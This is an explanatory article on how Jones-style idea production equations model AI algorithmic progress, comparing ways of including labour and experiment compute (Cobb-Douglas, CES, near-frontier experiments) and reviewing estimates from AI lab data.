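# Idea production equations for AI software, with experiment compute as an input

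## What is the Jones equation, and how is it applied to AI software?

An idea production function is an equation that relates the pace of discovery to how much effort people put into research and how much they have already discovered. Growth economists use these functions to explain why incomes in rich countries have kept rising for well over a century. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, published a standard version in 1995. Since about 2022, researchers studying AI have used it to describe how quickly the algorithms behind AI systems improve and whether that improvement is likely to speed up or slow down.

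In the economy-wide models, the research input is people. Machine learning researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas, and forecasts of AI progress can differ a lot depending on how compute enters the equation.

### Romer's model and Jones's objection

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them prevents another's, as with a car or an hour of an engineer's time. Ideas are nonrival, and this difference matters for growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program, whose code has to be written only once for a million workers to use it at the same time, whereas giving each of those workers a computer takes a million computers. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) quotes an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, which leaves the first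 no dimmer.

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) builds a theory of growth on this property. For example, a firm might spend 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk drive, then make 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design and developed a 30-megabyte drive, doubling the factories and workers as well would have tripled the total storage it produced. Better ideas therefore raise everyone's output at once, and income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head.

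Where do the ideas come from? Romer's answer was a very simple rule:

Ȧ = δ · H_A · A

Here A is the stock of ideas (in the model, a count of designs), Ȧ is the number of new ones per unit of time, H_A is the amount of skilled labour in research, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ · H_A. A constant number of researchers therefore yields constant percentage growth indefinitely, and twice as many researchers yield twice the growth rate. This is because each researcher's productivity is proportional to the existing stock of ideas. Unbounded growth in the model depends on this proportionality, and Romer called such growth "more like an assumption than a result". He assumed proportionality partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

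Jones (1995) pointed out in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million. Under Romer's rule, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. Instead, it showed no upward trend, and in France and Japan it fell. American income per person had also grown steadily for much longer. A trend line fitted to data from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 misses the actual 1987 figure by only about 5 percent.

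Counting researchers across several countries, to allow for ideas crossing borders, does not save the rule. The research workforce had grown in every country Jones examined, and a later count by Jones found that the combined number of researchers in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. For the rule to hold, some unrelated force would have to have slowed growth by just enough to cancel the effect of the extra researchers, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

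### The equation, term by term

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model to fit this evidence. The modification loosens the exponents:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · R^λ

- Ȧ is the flow of new ideas, in the same units as A.
- A is the existing stock of ideas.
- R is research effort. In the original setting this is a number of researchers, sometimes adjusted for their education.
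- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the flow of ideas from 1% more effort at one time.
- φ (phi) is the percentage change in the flow of ideas when the stock is 1% larger.

Romer's rule is the special case in which φ and λ both equal 1.

The two exponents capture different kinds of difficulty, and λ captures crowding at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because teams duplicate each other's work. The same total amount of research labor then produces fewer ideas when it is squeezed into less time. With λ at 0.5 and no influence from the existing stock of ideas, 100 researchers working for ten years find about three times as many ideas as 1,000 researchers working for one.

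φ is about accumulation over time, and it nets out two opposing forces. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more effective, which economists call "standing on shoulders". They can also leave less to discover. Jones compares this "fishing out" to a pond with only 100 fish in it, where each catch makes the next one harder. A φ of zero could mean that neither force operates, or that both do and they happen to cancel.

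Dividing the equation by A turns it into a statement about percentage growth:

Ȧ/A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

This is the same equation in a different form. (Jones acknowledges switching between the two forms in his own papers.) But β (beta) and φ are interpreted differently, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

### Two meanings of "harder to find"

The claim that ideas in a field are getting harder to find can mean that φ is below 0, meaning that past discoveries have depleted the pool and a team of fixed size now produces fewer new ideas per year than it used to. It can also mean only that β is above 0, so the same team produces a smaller *percentage* improvement each year. This second condition is much weaker, because it holds whenever φ is below 1. That includes every value between 0 and 1, where past ideas help and the team's absolute output keeps rising. AI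 researchers can therefore benefit greatly from their predecessors' work (φ above 0) even as percentage gains get harder (β above 0).

For example, suppose research effort is fixed, units are chosen so that θ · R^λ equals 1 per year, and φ = 0.5. The flow of new ideas is then the square root of A. If A starts at 1, the team produces 1 unit in the first year, a growth rate of 100%. When A reaches 4, the team produces 2 units a year, and the growth rate is 50%. When A reaches 16, it produces 4 units a year, four times as many as at the start, but the growth rate has fallen to 25%.

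| φ | Flow of new ideas at A = 1, 4, 16 | Growth rate at A = 1, 4, 16 | Years for A to go from 1 to 4, then from 4 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 100%, 6%, 0.4% | 7.5, then 120 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 100%, 25%, 6% | 3, then 12 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 100%, 50%, 25% | 2, then 4 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 16 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.4, then 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1, 8, 64 | 100%, 200%, 400% | 1, then 0.5 |

The rows fall into three regimes, depending on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI and labels the regimes for the case of constant effort. When φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, which the paper calls "fizzling out". When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

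For any constant φ below 1, growth "fizzles out" only in the sense that its percentage rate dwindles. The stock of ideas still grows without limit, roughly with the square of time at φ = 0.5. If φ stays constant above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time (after two years, in the bottom row). No real technology does that, so φ would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let φ vary and speak of temporary "growth spurts". Jones observes that a φ of 0.95 and a φ of 1 should have much the same economic consequences, even though only φ = 1 gives constant growth from constant effort.

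If β is positive, research effort must keep rising to stop the percentage growth rate of A from falling. Each time A doubles, the term A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β, so R^λ must rise by the same factor to compensate, which requires research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The usual summary number is the inverse of that exponent, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. At an unchanged growth rate, each doubling of effort is enough for two doublings of A if r is 2, but only half a doubling if r is 0.5. In a steady state, where effort and A each grow at a constant percentage rate, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort.

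Because r combines crowding and accumulation, a field with λ = 1 and β = 2 has the same r as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Over long periods of steady growth, the two fields are hard to tell apart, but they would respond differently to a sudden tripling of the research workforce. The flow of ideas would immediately triple in the first field and rise by about 73% in the second.

### Notation

Different papers write the equation with different letters. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the parameters, uses the β form, with I for research inputs. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a shorter account of the same work, their research group Epoch AI uses E for research effort, though other papers on AI reserve that letter for experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, written ε, instead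 of fixed exponents. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

| Source | Equation as written | Effort (R) | φ | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | Ȧ = δ·H_A·A | H_A | 1 | 1 | none, as β = 0 |
| Jones, *Time Series Tests* | Ȧ = δ·L_A·A^φ | L_A | φ | 1 | 1/(1 − φ) |
| Jones, *Growth and Ideas* | Ȧ = ν·H_A^λ·A^φ | H_A | φ | λ | λ/(1 − φ) |
| Jones, *Past and Future* | Ȧ/A = R^λ·A^(−β) | R | 1 − β | λ | λ/β |
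| Erdil and colleagues | Ȧ/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ | I | 1 − β | λ | λ/β |
| Epoch AI | Ȧ/A = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ | E | 1 − β | λ | λ/β |
| Cunningham and colleagues | general function of A and R | R | ε(Ȧ, A) | ε(Ȧ, R) | ε(Ȧ, R)/(1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |

The letters σ and γ also have different meanings in the literatures on economic growth and AI research. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, they measure returns to scale in the economy. In work on AI research, σ usually describes how easily labour and compute replace each other, and γ usually describes the weight of compute in research effort.

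### Evidence from outside AI

The main evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. In nearly every case, effort was rising substantially while results per unit of effort fell. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

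β can be estimated from the growth in chip density and effort. Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, so the 18-fold rise in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. If λ is 1, then 18 equals the total growth in density raised to the power β. The natural logarithm of that total growth is about 14, since density grew 35% a year, compounded continuously, for about four decades. The natural logarithm of 18 is 2.9, so β is 2.9 divided by 14, or about 0.2. Jones reports this value for Moore's Law, along with roughly 3 for productivity in the whole US economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

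On these measurements, φ is 0.8 for the chip industry and −2 for the US economy. The chip industry is the famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but its positive φ implies that past ideas made its researchers *more* productive in absolute terms.

Defenders of constant returns explained the economy-wide figures by arguing that a growing economy has more and more product lines, so the number of researchers per line may have stayed flat, and each line could still obey Romer's rule with β = 0. This is a reasonable explanation of aggregate data, and Bloom and colleagues gathered figures on single technologies partly to check it. If it is right, β should not be positive within a single technology such as chips or soybeans.

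The signs of these estimates are more trustworthy than their sizes, partly because it is hard to find a count of researchers that matches the technology. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not assemble a research series covering everything that had contributed to it, including generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

The values of β and r also depend on the units used to measure progress. If an analyst measures progress by the square of A instead of A, the growth rate doubles, β halves and r doubles, though nothing about the research has changed. A β of 3 for economy-wide productivity and 0.2 for transistor density therefore do not show that chip ideas are fifteen times easier to find. Squaring A can even flip the sign of φ, as when a β of 1.5 (φ = −0.5) becomes a β of 0.75 (φ = 0.25). Whether a field counts as "fishing out" or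 "standing on shoulders" thus depends partly on the measure chosen, though the sign of β is the same whichever power of A is used.

### From the economy to AI software

Applying the equation to AI requires a measure of the stock of ideas, A. The usual choice is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets a model to the same performance with a tenth of the compute, A is ten times as high. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The example covers only one fixed level of performance, which is now rather low, and the gain may differ at the frontier.

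If β = 0.5, a research team of fixed size would make percentage gains at about 1/26 of its original pace after a 700-fold rise in A. If β is positive in AI, labs have held off this kind of slowdown by adding people and chips. Estimates of r for software vary widely, from somewhat below 1 to well above it.

This measure puts algorithms and hardware in the same units. Multiplying efficiency, A, by training compute, T, gives effective compute, A × T. If a lab uses four times as much training compute as last year, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, it has twelve times the effective compute. Its new model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's algorithms on twelve times last year's compute.

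Compute plays more than one part in this story, and the parts belong in different places:

- Experiment compute, E, goes into trying out ideas: training small models to compare two methods, say, or running larger tests of a promising one. It is an input to research.
- Training compute, T, goes into the final training run of a model. It raises the model's performance through A × T, but the final run is not itself counted as research effort.
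- Inference compute runs models that are already trained. Most people meet it when a chatbot answers them. When the model is doing AI research, however, the compute that runs it (K) is a research input too, in the way that a researcher's working hours are.

A chip can do any of these jobs but only one at a time, so compute is rival, like a factory. Algorithmic ideas are nonrival, because once somebody finds a better way to train a model, every lab that knows of it can use it in every training run without leaving less for the others. Nonrival ideas aren't necessarily shared, though. Romer calls a good excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, and in his model every researcher has free access to the whole stock of knowledge. AI labs that keep their methods secret break that assumption, but the ideas remain nonrival.

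The other assumption that fits AI poorly concerns R. Romer assumed that only skilled people and existing knowledge produce new designs, which he called an extreme simplification. Growth economists also use a "lab equipment" approach, in which research uses the same mix of capital and labour as the rest of the economy, and Jones notes that his results carry over to it apart from some technicalities. That may not hold for AI, where labour and compute have grown at different rates and may be poor substitutes for each other. Erdil and colleagues list experiment compute among the inputs that an analyst of software progress could easily miss. Epoch AI points out that if progress depends on experiments, and better software does little to reduce the compute those experiments need, a model with labour alone will overstate the case for runaway improvement.

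Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute of AI researchers into a single input, R. This lets them apply estimates from decades of human research to research done by machines. It also assumes that the existing stock of ideas, A, affects every input in the same way, so that a larger A raises or lowers the productivity of an hour of human work and an hour of chip time by the same proportion.

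## Where can experiment compute enter the equation?

The Jones equation has a single term for research effort, R, but AI labs do research with at least two inputs, labour (L) and experiment compute (E). Economists and forecasters have built R from these inputs in six main ways, and the choice matters most when one input grows much faster than the other.

We can compare the equations by how much faster new ideas arrive when a lab's research labour suddenly rises tenfold, perhaps because AI systems take over much of the work, while its experiment compute stays the same. Suppose λ is 0.5, labour and compute have equal weight wherever both appear, and units are chosen so that both start at 1. The stock of ideas, A, has had no time to change, so the flow of new ideas rises with the square root of R.

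### Labour alone or compute alone

The simplest option is to set R equal to L and leave compute out:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · L^λ

The flow of ideas then rises by the square root of ten, or 3.2 times. Epoch AI used this form as a baseline for asking whether software research could be self-reinforcing. The form keeps AI comparable with fields such as chips and crops, where economists also measure effort in researchers. Epoch AI held the stock of compute constant and described this as conservative, since a growing stock could support faster growth in effort. But leaving compute out of the equation matters most when the stock is constant, because each researcher has less compute as labour grows.

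Leaving out compute also distorts estimates from past data. Suppose a lab's headcount doubled while its experiment compute quadrupled, and the true R is the geometric average of the two. R then rose by a factor of 2.8, or one and a half doublings. An analyst who counts only people sees one doubling, attributes all the progress to it, and overestimates the returns to research, r, by 50%.

Statistical tests may not detect a wrong choice of inputs. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of inputs makes the equation fit the record of progress significantly better than it does with λ = 0, where effort makes no difference. So the choice of inputs has to rest largely on arguments about how research works.

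The opposite extreme is to count only experiment compute:

Ȧ ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this form in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to examine how slower compute growth would affect the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. They justify this form by arguing that compute, not labour, may be the main bottleneck, and say they chose the assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple.

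In this version, ten times as much labour does not increase the flow of ideas. Taken literally, this means the lab could dismiss all its researchers without slowing down, so the form can only be an approximation for labs with plenty of labour and too few chips. It also rules out, by assumption, runaway software improvement on a fixed stock of compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model holds only while the approximation does.

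An appendix adds labour back into the equation. If labour and compute grow at similar rates, the new form reduces to the original. This is reassuring for a forecast in which both inputs slow down together, but it also means that we can't tell the two forms apart using data from a long period of joint growth. They give clearly different results only when the ratio of labour to compute changes a lot.

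### Cobb-Douglas: a trade-off that never runs out

Other models use both inputs. The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies them:

R = E^γ · L^(1−γ)

Here γ is the weight of compute. A 1% rise in labour raises research effort, R, by (1 − γ)%, however little compute each researcher has. If labour and compute have equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies R by 3.2 and the flow of ideas by 1.8.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) is an early application, with scientists and compute as inputs. The paper acknowledges that Cobb-Douglas makes scientists fairly easy to replace with compute. This affects its conclusions because the stock of compute in its model grows faster than the number of scientists. If scientists were harder to replace, the best investment plan might spend more on them.

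METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecasting note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a version that allows for partial automation:

Ȧ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the other tasks, so when f reaches 0.5, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ together replace λ. METR puts their sum between 0.8 and 1, with labour accounting for 12% to 35% of it, and calls its parameters educated guesses. At these values, ten times as much labour raises the flow of ideas by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.2.

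The main objection to Cobb-Douglas is that it never lets either input become a hard bottleneck. It implies that one researcher with unlimited compute would make unlimited progress, as would unlimited researchers sharing one chip. METR replies first that unlimited compute might really allow enormous progress, since developers could use it to build superintelligent AI within weeks and then find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. Its second reply is that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast period, so what happens at the extremes hardly affects the results. The second reply is more useful, but whether it works depends on how far the true production function is from Cobb-Douglas.

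### CES: a trade-off that can run out

A CES function adds one parameter, the elasticity of substitution σ:

R = [γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function inside the Jones equation because they saw a reasonable case for σ on either side of 1, the Cobb-Douglas value. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and choose better ones to run, so labour may be able to substitute for compute (σ above 1). But ideas eventually have to pass a compute-intensive test, so extra researchers may end up waiting for chips (σ below 1).

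With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to R = 1/(0.5/E + 0.5/L). Tenfold labour raises R to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82, and the flow of ideas to 1.35 times its old level. As labour grows without limit, R approaches 2 and the flow approaches 1.41 times its old level. With σ = 2, the flow has no upper limit, and tenfold labour raises it to 2.1 times its old level.

Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, treats labour and experiment compute as only slight complements. The median estimate that METR reports corresponds to a σ of about 0.87. The table shows what this σ would imply with equal weights and λ = 0.5 (the AI Futures Project has its own values for both).

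| Labour multiplied by | Flow of ideas, σ = 1 | Flow of ideas, σ = 0.87 | Flow of ideas, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 6.8 | 1.41 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 10 | 1.41 |

METR's second reply therefore holds up well if σ is 0.87, because Cobb-Douglas then overstates the flow of ideas by only about a fifth when the ratio changes 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, Cobb-Douglas overstates the flow by more than a factor of two for the same change.

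The AI Futures Project also separates two kinds of research labour. Coding determines how quickly a lab can implement experiments, and it enters the CES function alongside compute. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, determines how valuable each experiment is, and it multiplies the function's output. Automated coding therefore matters less and less as experiment compute becomes scarce, while better taste keeps helping. This seems better than treating all labour as one quantity, as Whitfill and Wu do, but it requires estimating how taste improves as AI systems do, and there is very little data on that.

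Both models also treat the weight γ as fixed, but a lab with abundant labour and scarce chips could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project expects that this might speed up progress after automation, but does not model it. In the CES function, this shift would lower γ, so a ceiling calculated from today's mix of research may be too low.

### Counting near-frontier experiments

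In the forms so far, the amount of compute a researcher needs has nothing to do with the size of the models under study. Whitfill and Wu see this as a potential problem. As a lab's best models grow, the lab may need to test ideas at a scale close to theirs, and each test then costs more. Their alternative replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments the lab can afford:

N = x · E/T

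T is the training compute of the lab's frontier model, so E/T is the number of full-size runs that its experiment compute would pay for. The factor x, which is at least 1, allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result accurately, x is 1,000. N then takes the place of E in the CES function. (Whitfill and Wu use the letter E for this number of experiments.)

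When only labour changes, the results are the same as before: with σ = 0.5, tenfold labour raises the flow of ideas 1.35 times. The results differ when the frontier model grows. If T rises tenfold while labour, experiment compute and x stay the same, the lab can run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments. R then falls to 1/(5 + 0.5), or 0.18, and the flow of ideas drops to 43% of its old level. Ten times the labour raises the flow only to 44% of that level, and unlimited labour only to 45%. To restore the old flow, the lab needs ten times the experiment compute.

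This table gives the change in the flow of ideas for each form, with σ = 0.5 in both CES rows.

| Form of R | Labour ×10 | Experiment compute ×10 | Training compute ×10 | Both kinds of compute ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment compute only | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| CES, raw compute | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1 | 1.35 |
| CES, near-frontier experiments | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 1 |

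Labs have expanded both kinds of compute together, so the last column is closest to what they have done. This expansion explains all the growth in research effort if experiment compute is the only input, but none of it if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because the lab runs about as many of those as before, though each is larger.

This difference matters mainly for interpreting past data. Once the lab's compute stops growing, T no longer changes, and the two CES forms behave identically for any given σ. But the σ an analyst infers from past data depends heavily on which form is right, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall on opposite sides of 1.

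### Spending shares as weights

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for R. They think the right one depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI researchers differ from human ones, and that both are poorly understood. Their analysis needs only the elasticity of R with respect to each input, which they estimate from the lab's budget.

If a lab minimises its costs, its budget shows the relative effects of its inputs on research. Suppose a lab spends $600 million on experiment compute, $300 million on researchers and $100 million on running AI researchers. If another dollar of experiments produced more research than another dollar of wages, the lab could shift money from wages to experiments and get more research at the same cost. Once it has minimised its costs, no such shift is left, so the last dollar spent on each input has the same effect on research.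 Raising each input by 1% would cost $6 million for experiments, $3 million for researchers and $1 million for AI researchers, so the effects on R must be in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. If raising all three by 1% raises R by 1%, the separate effects are 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1%, the same as the shares of spending.

In symbols, where S is an input's share of research spending and g is a growth rate:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

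The assumption that 1% more of every input raises R by 1% (constant returns to scale) is less restrictive than it looks. R is an index with no natural units, so if doubling every input less than doubles the flow of ideas, λ can account for the difference.

Cost minimisation is a stronger assumption. A fast-growing lab may want more researchers than it can recruit and train, and it may have bought chips years in advance or mainly to serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even when a lab doesn't optimise perfectly, its spending reflects its own beliefs about what each input is worth. That is reasonable if the lab is free to choose but misjudges, and less convincing if it can't hire the people it wants, since its wage bill then understates what it thinks another researcher would add.

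The shares also describe only small changes around the lab's current position. If the true function is CES with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to R at the start of the tenfold rise in labour, but only 0.09% by the end. An analyst who kept the original shares would get the Cobb-Douglas result and predict a flow of 1.8 times the old level, when the correct figure is 1.35 times. Spending shares are therefore well suited to measuring how research effort has grown from year to year, as long as the analyst updates them, but they aren't enough to predict how research would respond to a sudden, large increase in AI labour.

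Training compute may also belong in the equation. If the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, the compute term should be S_E · (g_E − g_T). In the example lab, 10% more experiment compute would then raise R by 6% if the frontier model stays the same size, but would not raise it at all if the frontier model also grows by 10%. Cunningham and colleagues leave T out of their formula for g_R, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute.

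Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the world economy, uses spending more directly. Its measure of software research effort is the total number of dollars invested, I:

Ȧ/A = θ · A^(−φ) · I^λ

(*GATE* writes S for A, and its φ is the β in the growth form of the Jones equation.) Counting dollars avoids tracking human and AI labour separately. Users who think human researchers will remain a bottleneck can choose a lower λ.

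Dollar spending is a poor measure of effort when the prices of inputs move in different directions. Suppose the lab in the running example starts with equal spending on labour and compute. If its labour increases tenfold at unchanged wages, total spending rises by a factor of 5.5 and the predicted flow of ideas by a factor of 2.3. If the new labour is nearly free, spending and the predicted flow hardly change, even though the lab has the same ten units of labour in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues correct for this by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in spending. They point out that no ready-made price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages do not.

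### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

Better software clearly makes AI labour cheaper. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + A · K/c

where H is human labour, K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the amount of effective compute each one needs. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. This assumes that efficiency gains in training carry over to inference. METR makes the same assumption, while Cunningham and colleagues, in an appendix, give inference its own measure of efficiency.

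*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the compute that runs automated researchers. In its model, better technology increases the research work that a unit of compute does and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper leaves a full account of compute's other roles to future research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes experiment compute but holds it constant, while AI labour grows in proportion to the level of software.

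Whether A should also multiply experiment compute depends on what counts as an experiment. If an experiment means training a model to some level of performance, then software that halves the compute needed to reach that level lets a lab run twice as many experiments with the same compute. But researchers might instead need runs of a certain size, or runs that keep up with the frontier, and the number of experiments a lab can run would be quite different in each case.

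| What a useful experiment requires | Compute per experiment | Number of experiments | If A rises tenfold | If T rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of performance | falls in proportion to A | proportional to A · E | ten times as many | no change |
| A fixed amount of compute | constant | proportional to E | no change | no change |
| A fixed fraction of the frontier run | rises in proportion to T | proportional to E/T | no change | a tenth as many |

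The middle row corresponds to the CES form with raw compute, and the bottom row to near-frontier experiments. Better software doesn't help in the bottom row, because it makes the frontier run more effective as well as the experimental runs. In effective compute, the lab has A · E for experiments and a frontier run takes A · T, so A cancels out of the ratio, leaving E/T. A lab whose algorithms become ten times as efficient can train a much better model with the same chips, but testing a change to that better model still takes the same share of those chips.

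The cancellation depends on the lab using its efficiency gains to push the frontier forward. It could instead keep its best model at the same level of performance and train each new version with less compute. T would then fall as A rose, and a fixed E would allow more experiments over time, as in the top row. A lab with a fixed stock of chips and a strong interest in faster research might well do this for a time, but over the past decade labs have mostly pushed the frontier forward.

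The answer probably also depends on the kind of idea. A lab may need only a short run to check that a change makes the same computation faster. A new architecture may need larger tests, because it can work well in small models and disappoint in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will speed up work on inference more than work on architectures, because inference results take fewer resources to verify. If so, no single row of the table describes all of AI research, and how much each row applies could change as labs use up the ideas that take few resources to test.

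### When small experiments predict large ones

Labs with good methods of extrapolation can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one, but a high x doesn't remove the bottleneck if x is constant. Whitfill and Wu point out that the size of a constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ or the conditions for runaway growth. In the CES function, multiplying the number of experiments by a constant has the same effect as choosing a different weight γ. A lab with x = 1,000 runs more experiments than a lab with x = 1, but if T rises tenfold and E stays the same, both can run only a tenth as many as before.

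The effect of a rise in T depends on whether x also grows. Suppose that experiments of one fixed size remain informative however large the frontier model becomes. Each tenfold rise in T then makes them a ten times smaller fraction of the frontier run, so x rises tenfold and exactly offsets the fall in E/T. The number of experiments then depends only on E, and the near-frontier form reduces to the CES form with raw compute. The two forms are the ends of a range. In between, if x rose with the square root of T, a tenfold rise in T would cut the flow of ideas in the running example to 69% of its old level, compared with 43% if x were constant and no fall if x were proportional to T.

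AI systems could also raise x by becoming better than humans at extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu mention this possibility but keep x fixed, which assumes that AI systems have no such advantage. Better extrapolation is one of the more plausible ways for extra labour to relieve a shortage of compute. Like the AI Futures Project's "research taste", it increases the information gained from each unit of compute.

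Labs might also change which algorithms they look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs have developed algorithms suited to large training runs partly because they expected to have ever more compute. A lab with limited compute has little reason to look for methods that help only at a scale it can't reach, and it couldn't test them. If the limit lasted, the lab might search for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Its small experiments would then be informative whether or not their results held for large models, because the lab would be building small ones.

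## What do data from AI labs say about the role of compute?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of how strongly labour and compute complement each other in AI research. Epoch AI pointed to a figure that Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated for another part of the economy. Whitfill and Wu used the choices of AI labs to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. Their estimate is 2.58 if research uses raw compute, and −0.10 if it uses near-frontier experiments.

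### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

The method relies on how labs respond to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab that minimises its costs should respond by giving each researcher more compute, and σ determines how much more:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise tenfold relative to compute prices, compute per researcher rises 3.2-fold when σ is 0.5, tenfold when σ is 1, and 100-fold when σ is 2. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, its share of the research budget grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

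Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using.

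The labs didn't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it by dividing the training compute of each lab's released models by three. They chose this ratio because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. The regression for near-frontier experiments adds training compute, and the estimate falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

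### Why the same data give opposite answers

A simplified example shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose that over a decade a lab's headcount rises tenfold, its experiment compute and training compute each rise 1,000-fold, and wages rise tenfold relative to compute prices.

If raw compute is the input, σ is 2, because compute per researcher has risen 100-fold while the price of compute has fallen tenfold relative to wages. If near-frontier experiments are the input, σ is 0.5. Each experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute, so its price has risen 100-fold relative to wages. The lab runs as many experiments as before with ten times the researchers, so experiments per researcher have fallen tenfold.

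In both calculations, spending on compute has risen tenfold relative to spending on wages. The spending data are consistent with the lab spending more on compute because it was a bargain, but also with the lab spending more because experiments had become expensive and it couldn't do without them.

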